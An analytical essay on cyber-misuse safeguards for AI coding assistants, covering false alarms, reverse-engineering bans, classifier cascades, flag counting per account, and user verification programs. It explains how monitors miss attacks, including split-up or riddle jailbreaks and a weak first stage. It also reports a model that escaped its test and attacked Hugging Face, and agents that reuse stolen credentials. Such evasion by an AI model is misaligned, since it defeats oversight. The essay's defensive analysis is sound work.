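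Users sometimes can't tell that a safeguard has affected them. In February 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that the older GPT-5.2 had produced a response (*Ask HN*, 2026). According to a later post in that forum thread, the problem came back even after the user went through OpenAI's verification. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted what appears to be an OpenAI plan to start notifying people whose requests it reroutes.

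The log records which model answered but not why, so it is not proof that a cyber classifier was responsible. Still, OpenAI had warned that while it calibrated its safeguards, they might affect developers and security professionals.

Anthropic also tried hidden restrictions on a different kind of request. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with limits on help with developing advanced AI models, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The model still answered, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Anthropic later apologized and decided to make these limits visible. Its cyber fallbacks already came with a notice. A visible fallback wastes less of a developer's time because they can switch back or start over instead of searching for the cause of bad code.

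The broadest evidence is Anthropic's admission that its July classifier flagged more benign requests in routine coding and debugging. Unlike an individual complaint, the admission covers the whole product and comes from the company that can measure it.

A false alarm can be especially harmful during an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its systems and sent logs of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, according to the company's account as quoted by The Stack. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." It did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

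Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, writes that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. It also identifies the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from a test in which its guardrails were removed. Few developers will be in this position, but anyone who investigates a break-in has to handle the attacker's material, so classifiers may flag much of this work when delays matter most.

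### Bans over reverse engineering

In October and November 2026, some people lost their accounts because of mistaken flags. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made it easy to reverse-engineer a device's software with a coding agent. People used it to remove ads from smart TVs and revive gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, collected reports that Claude Code was refusing this kind of work and that OpenAI was warning, restricting or banning Codex users who tried it.

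*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, from the privacy site VPNLab, describes three Codex cases. On October 12, a user reported that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried to use Codex. On October 23, a user who had been working on Samsung TVs reported a ban that cost about $500, and insisted that the work had never involved finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. On November 2, a developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code.

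Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on October 26 that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. If so, these were mistakes under OpenAI's own rules as well as false alarms about intent. By November 10, OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts were affected or whether it would restore them. Outsiders know only what the users say about their own conduct, and some bans may have had other reasons.

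Writing in 404 Media, Koebler interprets the blocks as large AI companies protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their own devices. OpenAI's explanation is more likely. Matt Brown, a penetration tester who analyzes devices, told 404 Media that every block he had seen on reverse engineering fell in the "cyber" category, which suggests that the security filter is too broad. Brown attributes the blocks to pressure on AI companies not to help criminals. Koebler also mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a tool for taking apart games, but its author closed it after objections from other people who do this work, not because of an AI company.

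Anthropic's blocks look more deliberate. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 lists searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs among the tasks that trigger a fallback. Such searches closely resemble ordinary reverse engineering. Users have filed several complaints on Claude Code's issue tracker since September, including one from someone working on a network driver for their own 3D printer. Anthropic's usage policy does not rule out security research on users' own systems, but the classifier screens the task without information about who owns the printer. The consequences were milder than at OpenAI, since reports of bans concerned only Codex.

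### A developer securing his own product

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a developer's angry account of asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He used open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 to confirm that the flaw was real, help fix it and check the result. He could have applied for verified access, but objected to the wait and the identity check.

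This is one developer's account, and he does not give the prompts that led to the block. It still illustrates a problem with sorting requests by category. Anthropic classes secure coding as benign and exploit writing as high-risk dual use, but a careful developer may want to show that a flaw can be exploited before fixing it, then try the exploit again afterward. This developer also complains that Claude won't help him check whether published exploits would work against his own services. Those blocks are probably intentional, even though he means no harm.

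### The load on reviewers

If people reviewed all 107,990 flags in the example month at five minutes each, they would need about 9,000 hours, or 56 full-time staff working 160 hours a month. The false positive rate determines most of this load:

| False positive rate | Flags | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers | Review time per malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,007,900 | 84,000 | 525 | 10.5 hours |
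| 0.1% | 107,990 | 9,000 | 56 | 67 minutes |
| 0.01% | 17,999 | 1,500 | 9 | 11 minutes |

At an assumed $50 an hour, the reviews in the middle row would cost $450,000 a month, or $4.50 per account. A service with Codex's 1.6 million users and the same traffic per user would need about 900 reviewers. Reviewers would probably need more than five minutes to judge a session with 110 tool calls.

Providers avoid most of the work of reviewing false alarms by not having people read every flag. OpenAI, for example, sends only certain high-risk cases to human reviewers, but it warns that false positives can delay the detection of real attackers.

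A small staff shortage can cause such a delay. Suppose the provider in the example hires 50 reviewers instead of 56, and they read flags in the order they arrive. They can handle 96,000 flags a month, so the backlog grows by about 12,000 each month. After six months, it contains about 72,000 flags, and a new flag waits about three weeks for a reviewer. One attacker in the cases Anthropic described in September 2026 used a stolen API key for about that long. The provider could review the most suspicious flags first, but flags on attackers whose requests look routine would then wait even longer.

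Long runs of false alarms can also make reviewers less careful, an effect security teams call alert fatigue. Axelsson expected most people to lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts were false, and in the example month 93% are. The low-prevalence effect found in baggage screeners is a related danger, although malicious cases are far more common among flagged requests than bombs are in luggage. How much either effect harms the review of AI misuse is unknown, because that work differs from watching a control panel or an X-ray screen.

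If reviewers tire, the whole system's recall falls. Suppose rested reviewers recognize 90% of the malicious requests they see and tired ones recognize 60%. The classifier flags 80% of malicious requests, so combined recall falls from 72% to 48%. The reviewers' accuracy might not reveal the problem, since someone who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 93% of the time.

### The case for a broad filter

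Anthropic's main reply to complaints is that a broad filter allowed it to release the model sooner. It wrote that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by "weeks or months". It gave no such estimate for cybersecurity, but it defends its large safety margin there in much the same way, as a tradeoff it accepted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

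For most users, this is a good argument. In the uneven version of the example month, 99% of accounts lose an average of five minutes each, a small loss compared with getting a much better model a month earlier. Osmani expressed a similar view in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, after using the model for several weeks. He called it the most capable model he had used for real work and described the friction from its guardrails as "a solvable early-days problem". Anthropic later reduced fallbacks, which gives some support to his claim that the problem is solvable.

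Security professionals benefit less, but a fallback may still leave them no worse off than a delayed release would have. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, they would have used an older model for everything. With a fallback, they use one only for requests the classifier flags. This argument does not cover bans or flags that ruin a long task, and it weakens over time. In November, Claude Code was still sending flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic had used for this in July, even though Anthropic had released two new versions of Fable since then. The developer who was trying to secure his own product complained that the older model resisted his requests too.

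Some of these users are leaving. Brown is buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". Departures like this can make a classifier look better than it is. If half of the 1,000 security professionals in the example left, false flags would fall from about 99,500 to 74,500, and precision would rise from 7.4% to 9.7%. The classifier would be no better at recognizing attackers, and 500 people who do defensive work would have lost access to the model.

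## Checking a flagged request a second time

A second automated check can clear many false alarms before they reach a developer or a reviewer. A fast classifier screens every request, and a slower, more accurate one examines only those the first one flags. Because a first flag leads to another test instead of a block, the provider can set the fast classifier to flag far more requests than users would otherwise tolerate.

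### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

In OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, described in the first section, the fast classifier checks only for cybersecurity content. Anything it flags goes to the "safety reasoner", a slower language model that assigns a category, which determines whether the user may see the response.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In higher-risk cases, if these classifiers suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the answer stops. If not, the answer resumes after a short wait. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. It also uses activations to help identify the topic, and a flag from any topic classifier is enough to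 send text to the safety reasoner. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has the same design.

Anthropic and Google have built similar systems, and their researchers have published more about costs and errors.

### What the first stage saves

Checking every request with a language model as capable as the assistant could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. If the first stage escalates only a share of requests to the second, the average cost is:

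cost per request = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the average compute per request used by each stage. In an early version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on a request takes 1 unit of compute, the average request takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so escalating fewer requests would save little.

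They then replaced the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The whole system's computation then depends almost entirely on the share of traffic it escalates, which was 5.5%.

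| Anthropic's system | Relative computing cost | Refusals on live traffic | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two language-model classifiers in series | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| A probe, then a language-model classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

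These systems screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks. The jailbreak rates are rough, since testers found only one serious jailbreak in the last system and two in the second. The fall in computing costs is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), though part of the saving comes from newer and more efficient classifier models.

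In Google DeepMind's design, which does target cyber misuse, Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and call a language model as the second stage only for scores in between. One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped. Their measure of error gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a harmless security request, so it mostly reflects how the system treats people who don't work in security.

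Escalating only uncertain scores saves more computation when the uncertain band is narrow. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 around the threshold escalates only borderline cases, while a margin of 0.15 escalates every score from 0 to 0.30, and the second stage then accounts for most of the computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea inside a single probe, which computes its more demanding terms only if the simpler ones leave the answer uncertain.

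For short requests, the savings may not matter much. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a test of language models that screen web traffic for attacks, estimates that screening ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with one fast model and $614,000 with another. At those prices, screening the example month's 100 million requests would cost about $2,500 or $17,000, compared with $450,000 for human review of the flags. But the paper's web requests used only about 600 tokens each. Coding agents send whole files, and requests a hundred times as long would raise the more expensive model's bill to about $1.7 million a month. Escalating only 5% of them to that model would reduce the bill to about $84,000, plus the cost of the first stage.

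### How the errors combine

When a system flags a request only if both stages flag it, its error rates are:

combined recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on the malicious requests escalated

combined false positive rate = first-stage false positive rate × second-stage false positive rate on the benign requests escalated

Combined recall can't exceed the first stage's recall, because the second stage checks only the requests that the first stage flagged. The combined false positive rate can't exceed the first stage's either, but how far it falls depends on what share of the benign requests flagged by the first stage are cleared by the second.

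A provider can multiply the rates it has measured for each stage on average traffic only if the stages' errors are independent, meaning that a benign request wrongly flagged by the first stage is no more likely than any other benign request to be wrongly flagged by the second.

Suppose that in the example month, the first stage escalates 90% of malicious requests and 5% of benign ones. On average traffic, the second stage has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 2%. Recall stays at 85% for escalated requests in both versions of the cascade below:

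| System | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9,000 | 4,999,500 | 0.2% |
| Second stage alone | 8,500 | 1,999,800 | 0.4% |
| Both, with independent errors | 7,650 | 99,990 | 7.1% |
| Both, if the second stage wrongly flags 15% of escalated benign requests | 7,650 | 749,925 | 1.0% |

When their errors are independent, two poor classifiers do about as well as the single good one in the first section. In the last row, they produce seven and a half times as many false flags.

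In the last row, the second stage can still have an average false positive rate of 2% over all benign traffic if it wrongly flags 15% of the benign requests that the first stage escalates and about 1.3% of the rest. A provider that had tested each stage separately on ordinary traffic would see the same four rates in both cases, so it could not tell whether to expect a precision of 7.1% or 1.0%.

The errors could overlap even more. If the first stage escalated every benign request that the second stage wrongly flags, the cascade would have the same 2% false positive rate as the second stage alone, though it would cost less to run. Overlap matters much less for recall. With these rates, combined recall must be between 75% and 85%, while the combined false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%.

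### Why the stages make the same mistakes

The last row of the table shows the realistic risk. A topic filter removes requests for web pages, spreadsheets and games, which the second stage would rarely have flagged anyway. The remaining requests are for security work, where the second stage is much more likely to flag a harmless request.

Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless security prompts, such as requests to explain a famous breach or review code for flaws. It wrongly flagged 19.7% of longer security conversations that never turned malicious.

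Suppose that 1% of the example month's benign requests resemble those security prompts, and that a topic filter escalates only these and 90% of the malicious requests to Flash. Flash misses 8.6% of short attack prompts, so the cascade would catch 8,228 malicious requests. If the two stages' errors were independent, there would be about 4,400 false flags and precision would be 65%. At Flash's measured false-positive rate for security prompts, there would be about 141,000 false flags and precision would be 5.5%. Actual precision could be higher, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that looked like attacks, and much security work is more routine.

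Anthropic's results show a similar overlap on live traffic. The classifier that read prompts and responses together refused 0.038% of traffic when it checked all of it. Anthropic then put a first stage in front of a newer classifier with the same target for false alarms, so that only about 10% of traffic reached it. If the errors had been independent, refusals should have fallen to roughly 0.004%, but they fell only to 0.036%. The older and newer classifiers were different models, and some of the refusals were presumably correct, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the first stage escalated nearly everything the second would have refused.

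Two checks can also miss the same violations. On a set of difficult cyber examples, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 caught 74.9% of violations in prompts, 79.8% in responses and 80.6% overall. OpenAI does not define the overall figure, but it probably counts conversations in which the system flagged either the prompt or the response, because it is higher than the other two. If the misses had been independent, the overall figure would have been about 95%.

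Developers try to reduce this overlap by building safeguards in different ways. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a language-model classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two language-model classifiers did. They also found that averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. This comparison used attacks, so it is evidence about missed attacks. It is less clear whether the two also make different mistakes on honest requests, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

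### Attacks that the first stage misses

An attacker has to evade only one stage of a cascade like this. The first stage, which uses less compute, is often easier to evade, and a request that gets past it never reaches the better classifier.

*Escalate or Close* shows how much a weak first stage can lose. It tested detection of path traversal, an attack that tricks a website into revealing files outside its public folders. The detectors had not trained on this kind of attack. A fast language model working alone caught 99% of the attacks. The researchers then put a cheaper filter in front that forwarded only the 20% of traffic it ranked as most suspicious:

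| First stage | Path traversal attacks caught by the cascade |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Set of hand-written rules | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| Model based on short runs of text | 19% |

The rules did well here but badly elsewhere. With the rules as its first stage, the cascade caught only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave 80% of these attacks a score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic. Improving the second stage could not have recovered those attacks.

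A provider can raise recall by escalating a request if any of several first-stage classifiers flags it, as OpenAI does. If two classifiers each escalate 90% of malicious and 5% of benign requests, and their errors are independent, they escalate 99% of malicious and 9.75% of benign requests between them, so the second stage has to check almost twice as many requests. With the same 15% false positive rate on escalated benign requests, precision in the example month falls from 1.0% to 0.6%, while combined recall rises from 76.5% to 84%.

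Strengthening the first stage does not stop attackers who can fool both stages. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which real attackers cannot do, and OpenAI worked to block the particular jailbreaks the testers reported.

### Evidence that the first stage lacked

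A more capable second model gives only limited help. Kramár and colleagues tested 16 classifiers on short attack prompts and harmless security prompts. Dividing each classifier's recall by its false positive rate gives likelihood ratios from 3.5 to 18. If 0.9% of security requests are malicious, the hypothetical rate used in the earlier section on prevalence, even a ratio of 18 gives a precision of only 14%. Experts labelled the prompts by what was requested, so the ratios for malicious intent would probably be lower. A larger model may not do better either. In OpenAI's tests on two public collections of unsafe content, the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of its open-weight safety reasoner scored almost the same.

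The second check needs evidence that separates malicious requests from the harmless ones flagged with them. Some of this evidence is in the conversation. Attackers got past Anthropic's older classifiers by hiding pieces of a forbidden question in separate functions of a program, or by having the model answer in riddles. The prompt and the response could each look harmless alone. When Anthropic switched to a classifier that assessed them together, refusals on live traffic and the rate of serious jailbreaks both fell by about half. The new classifier also used a larger model to assess responses, which may explain some of the improvement.

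The user's repository and the commands an agent runs can provide more evidence. They may show that an exploit is aimed at a test server on the user's own machine. In the earlier example of testers and intruders, knowing whether the assistant attacked a live outside system had a likelihood ratio of 8. Evidence that strong would increase precision from 1.0% to 7.5% in the case above.

Proof of authorization could work about as well. The provider could ask each flagged user to prove control of the target system, for instance by placing a particular file on it. If 90% of honest users and 5% of attackers can do this, then 95% of attackers and 10% of honest users fail, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Clearing everyone who passes would reduce false flags from about 750,000 to 75,000 and raise precision to 8.8%, but lower recall from 76.5% to about 73%.

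Combining both kinds of evidence would give a precision of about 44% if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because penetration testers often attack a client's live system, where their commands look like an intruder's and they may also be unable to place a file on the server. A signed agreement that the client confirms would be better evidence, though much slower to check.

Asking users what they are doing takes less work, but an attacker can lie. Questions work better when the user has no reason to deceive the provider. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), if a separate monitor flags an AI agent's action as possibly unauthorized, ChatGPT or Codex may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. The user knows what the agent was supposed to do and usually wants to stop it from going wrong. Someone suspected of planning an attack has every reason to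 give an innocent answer, so asking them is useful mainly when the provider can verify the answer.

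## Judging accounts over time and verifying users

Providers can learn more about a user from a month of requests than from any single request, so they can count flags by account. They can also ask people who do security work to prove who they are.

### Counting flags by account

When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three weak signals, each ten times as common among attackers as among other users, have a combined ratio of 1,000, compared with 800 for a single flag in the example month. One account in 1,000 is malicious in that month, so an account that showed all three signals would have about an even chance of belonging to an attacker.

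Flags from one classifier can add up in a similar way. Suppose the provider investigates every account that gets at least five flags in a month. Each attacker sends 100 malicious requests and gets about 80 flags, so the rule catches all 100 attackers. An attacker who sends requests at a steady pace gets the fifth flag in about two days.

If every benign account has the same false positive rate of 0.1%, it averages one false flag a month. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur, gives the chance of five or more:

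1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.37%

The rule would therefore catch about 366 of the 99,900 benign accounts by chance. Of the 466 accounts caught in total, 100 (21%) would be malicious, whereas only 7.4% of individual flags are correct. At an hour per account, reviewers would need 466 hours, compared with about 9,000 to read every flag.

This result assumes that false flags fall on users at random, but security professionals probably get far more of them than other users. Suppose again that the classifier flags 5% of the requests from 1,000 security professionals and 0.05% of everyone else's benign requests. The rule then catches only about 17 ordinary accounts but all 1,000 professionals, and precision falls to 9%. If the provider verifies 90% of the professionals and judges them separately, the rule catches 100 attackers, 100 unverified professionals and 17 ordinary users. Precision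 rises to 46%, assuming no attacker gets verified.

Precision by account depends on the number of flags required:

| Flags needed in a month | Same rate for all benign accounts | Professionals flagged more often | Professionals flagged more often, 90% judged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 21% | 9.0% | 46% |
| 7 | 92% | 9.1% | 50% |

In the second column, a stricter rule soon removes nearly all the mistakes. In the third, precision stops rising at about 9%, because a penetration tester's 50 false flags all have the same cause and so are hardly better evidence of malice than one flag.

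A threshold of 70 flags would catch nearly all the attackers and only a few of the professionals, but only because each attacker in the example sends 100 malicious requests. An attacker who sent 60 would get about 48 flags, roughly as many as a typical professional.

The rule also often misses attackers who need little help. If an attacker sends only five malicious requests, the classifier flags all five about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 33%). False flags on the attacker's 995 harmless requests would raise the chance of reaching five flags to about half. Lowering the threshold to three would catch more than nine in ten such attackers, but precision would fall to about 4%. Counting flags per account also works poorly when people spread misuse over many innocuous requests or several accounts.

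Old flags also have to expire. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user gets an average of six false flags a year. If the provider never deleted any, more than 70% of these users would reach five flags within a year.

### What OpenAI does with an account's record

OpenAI keeps a running record of each account's risk, using what it calls strikes, to decide whether to warn, restrict, suspend or ban the user. Automated systems and, in some high-risk cases, experts assess how much harm the account could do and what the user seems to intend. OpenAI calls enforcement by account "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expects its monitor to flag some valuable work.

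Having several penalties makes sense when precision is low. In the uneven version of the example month, banning every account with five flags would remove ten innocent professionals for each attacker. Asking the account holders to verify their identity would do much less harm. OpenAI required this of people who often used GPT-5.3-Codex for high-risk dual-use work if they wanted to keep that access.

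An account's record can also affect how a model responds to later requests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher-risk, in which the model refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. Monitors also examine more context for these accounts. This is a reasonable application of Bayes' rule, since a request is more likely to be malicious if it comes from an account with a suspicious history. But if the earlier flags were mistakes, an honest tester gets more refusals because of them.

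Some restrictions are temporary. Extra checks on an account end after recent activity becomes less risky, although new flags can extend them. OpenAI says a notice about these checks does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. A company that loses API access to the cyber models by mistake can ask OpenAI's support to restore it before a seven-day period ends. If the company attaches identifiers to its end users' traffic, OpenAI reviews the case and warns the user before suspending them. Without those identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization.

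### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for vetted security users, with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Members can use it for penetration testing, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, testing ways to evade detection, and reverse engineering malware, if the work is authorized. They still may not steal data, deploy malware, or run destructive tests, according to OpenAI's original announcement. Members who often seek help with harmful actions can lose access.

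In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its wider program for giving defenders cyber models and tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue, the starting point for most defenders, offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate safeguards that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for vulnerability research and exploit work.

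The two tiers address different causes of refusals. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests such as chaining exploits and bypassing authentication:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference here, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself had learned to refuse such requests. It made a large difference for more routine defense, where both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with Daybreak Blue, completed every task in a test of finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities. A more precise classifier would help many defenders, but not a penetration tester whose requests the model itself refuses.

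Individuals and organizations can apply for either tier, Blue or Red. OpenAI verifies their identity, limits the approved uses, requires legal statements about the work and continues to monitor them. Since September 1, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm the account's owner is signing in. Approval for Blue covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, and Red requires a separate approval. OpenAI's enterprise terms let it require the customer to cover third parties' claims, without the usual limits on liability, if someone misuses the approved credentials.

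In November OpenAI added a newer model to the program. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. API customers must also list the internet addresses from which they will use it. This makes stolen credentials less useful from other addresses, but an authorized user can still misuse the model from an approved one.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

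Anthropic reorganized its own program in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Testing critical infrastructure such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
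| Main checks | Identity or business, account security, description of the work | Also evidence of security work and staff background checks | Also authority to test such systems, with a review involving the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

An individual must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. An in-house team needs evidence of the organization's security program and the team's experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for all tiers accept conditions on account security, such as replacing API keys at least every seven days.

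Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards on its Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models for approved users. Verified users get Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of the widely available Fable 5.1. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also warns members that classifiers may sometimes block work their tier allows. Security work for clients needs another approval.

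Neither company appears to have published how many people apply to these programs or how many it accepts. The closest figure is for a narrower group. About 200 organizations had access to Mythos in June 2026, before the Cyber Verification Program included that model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

### How much verification proves

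Verification adds evidence that the text of a request doesn't contain. Suppose that 900 of the example month's 1,000 professionals and two of its 100 attackers pass. Professionals are then 45 times as likely to pass as attackers, so passing lowers the odds of malice from 1:10 to 1:450. This is much stronger evidence than the evidence of live attacks in the earlier example, which had a likelihood ratio of 8. But the number of attackers who pass is invented, and no one outside the companies can check it.

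Even if only two attackers were verified, about one verified account in 451 would be malicious, more than twice the rate for all accounts. Attackers have a strong reason to seek verified access, so the provider can't treat verification as proof of innocence. Airport PreCheck has a similar weakness, but verified users of an AI model may get more powerful tools as well as lighter screening.

These checks also do not establish that a particular test is authorized. An accredited firm can attack the wrong system, and a qualified employee can act without permission. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that they approve tests in advance, but this does not show that the owner of a given server agreed. Continued monitoring therefore makes sense, even though it still falsely flags some honest members. The provider can compare each member with other professionals, or with the member's own past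 activity, instead of with people who build web shops.

### Privacy and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

To judge an account over time, a provider has to keep some record of the account's activity. This conflicts with zero data retention, where the provider analyzes prompts and responses and then discards them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that instant deletion makes it impossible to connect parts of an attack spread across sessions and accounts. The company therefore introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 in June 2026. The change did not affect consumer plans because Anthropic already kept their data.

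The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* reported that the change put off some businesses. Banks, law firms and hospitals hold information that few outsiders are allowed to see. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that stored conversations about security work may also describe weaknesses in a company's own product. An intruder who stole them could learn about flaws the company had not yet fixed.

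Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and opened as a public beta in November. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials.
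3. When they find such a pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer, which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security staff look into it using the records they hold.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. She also cites an attack on about 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A classifier that read each request separately could miss the connection between those agents and sessions. The monitoring can also detect an agent that exceeds its user's instructions, and the user may want that warning as much as the provider does.

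Handing the review to the customer may improve accuracy as well as privacy. A bank's security team can ask a colleague whether the bank authorized a test, which Anthropic could not tell from the commands alone. However, the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes. Under the five-flag rule, a company with 1,000 ordinary developers would get a false alert about once every six months. If it also had 20 security professionals with 50 false flags each, it would get 20 more false alerts every month unless it judged those professionals separately.

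The arrangement works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the alert. Anthropic offers it only to eligible organizations, which should reduce this risk, but a dishonest employee could still be the one who controls the alerts.

It also leaves out many of the people with privacy concerns. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models remain under the June policy. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires retention too, although organizations with an exemption can use it without retention for internal work. OpenAI treats Trusted Access and zero retention as separate permissions.

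### Researchers outside the programs

Verification can make honest people who don't have it look much more suspicious. In the example, a flagged account has a 9% chance of being malicious before anyone is verified. After the provider moves 900 verified professionals out of the group, the chance rises to 46%, even though the 100 who remain haven't changed their behavior. They might be freelancers without the right documents, people who won't send a company their ID, or researchers who cannot accept data retention.

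Under Anthropic's rules, independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers checking vulnerabilities, but not for Red Team Access, which covers exploit development and is only for organizations. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, so a freelancer working alone would not qualify that way. A freelancer's registered firm might still qualify if it has a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. OpenAI's Daybreak Red is open to individuals in principle, but OpenAI has to approve them.

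Anthropic replies that ordinary secure development does not require the program, and people it rejects can apply again after seven days. An ID check and a two-day wait for Defense Access seem reasonable for someone who loses a working day a month to false flags, but a developer who is mistakenly blocked once a year needs a more precise classifier instead.

Anthropic is also trying to give people the results of security work without direct access to the model. *Claude Security*, its scanning product, can use Mythos 5 to examine a customer's code and list flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than letting users prompt the model, because they can't ask it for an exploit. The approach avoids much of the problem of judging intent, but it suits only predictable tasks. At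 launch, the Mythos scans were also limited to enterprise customers.

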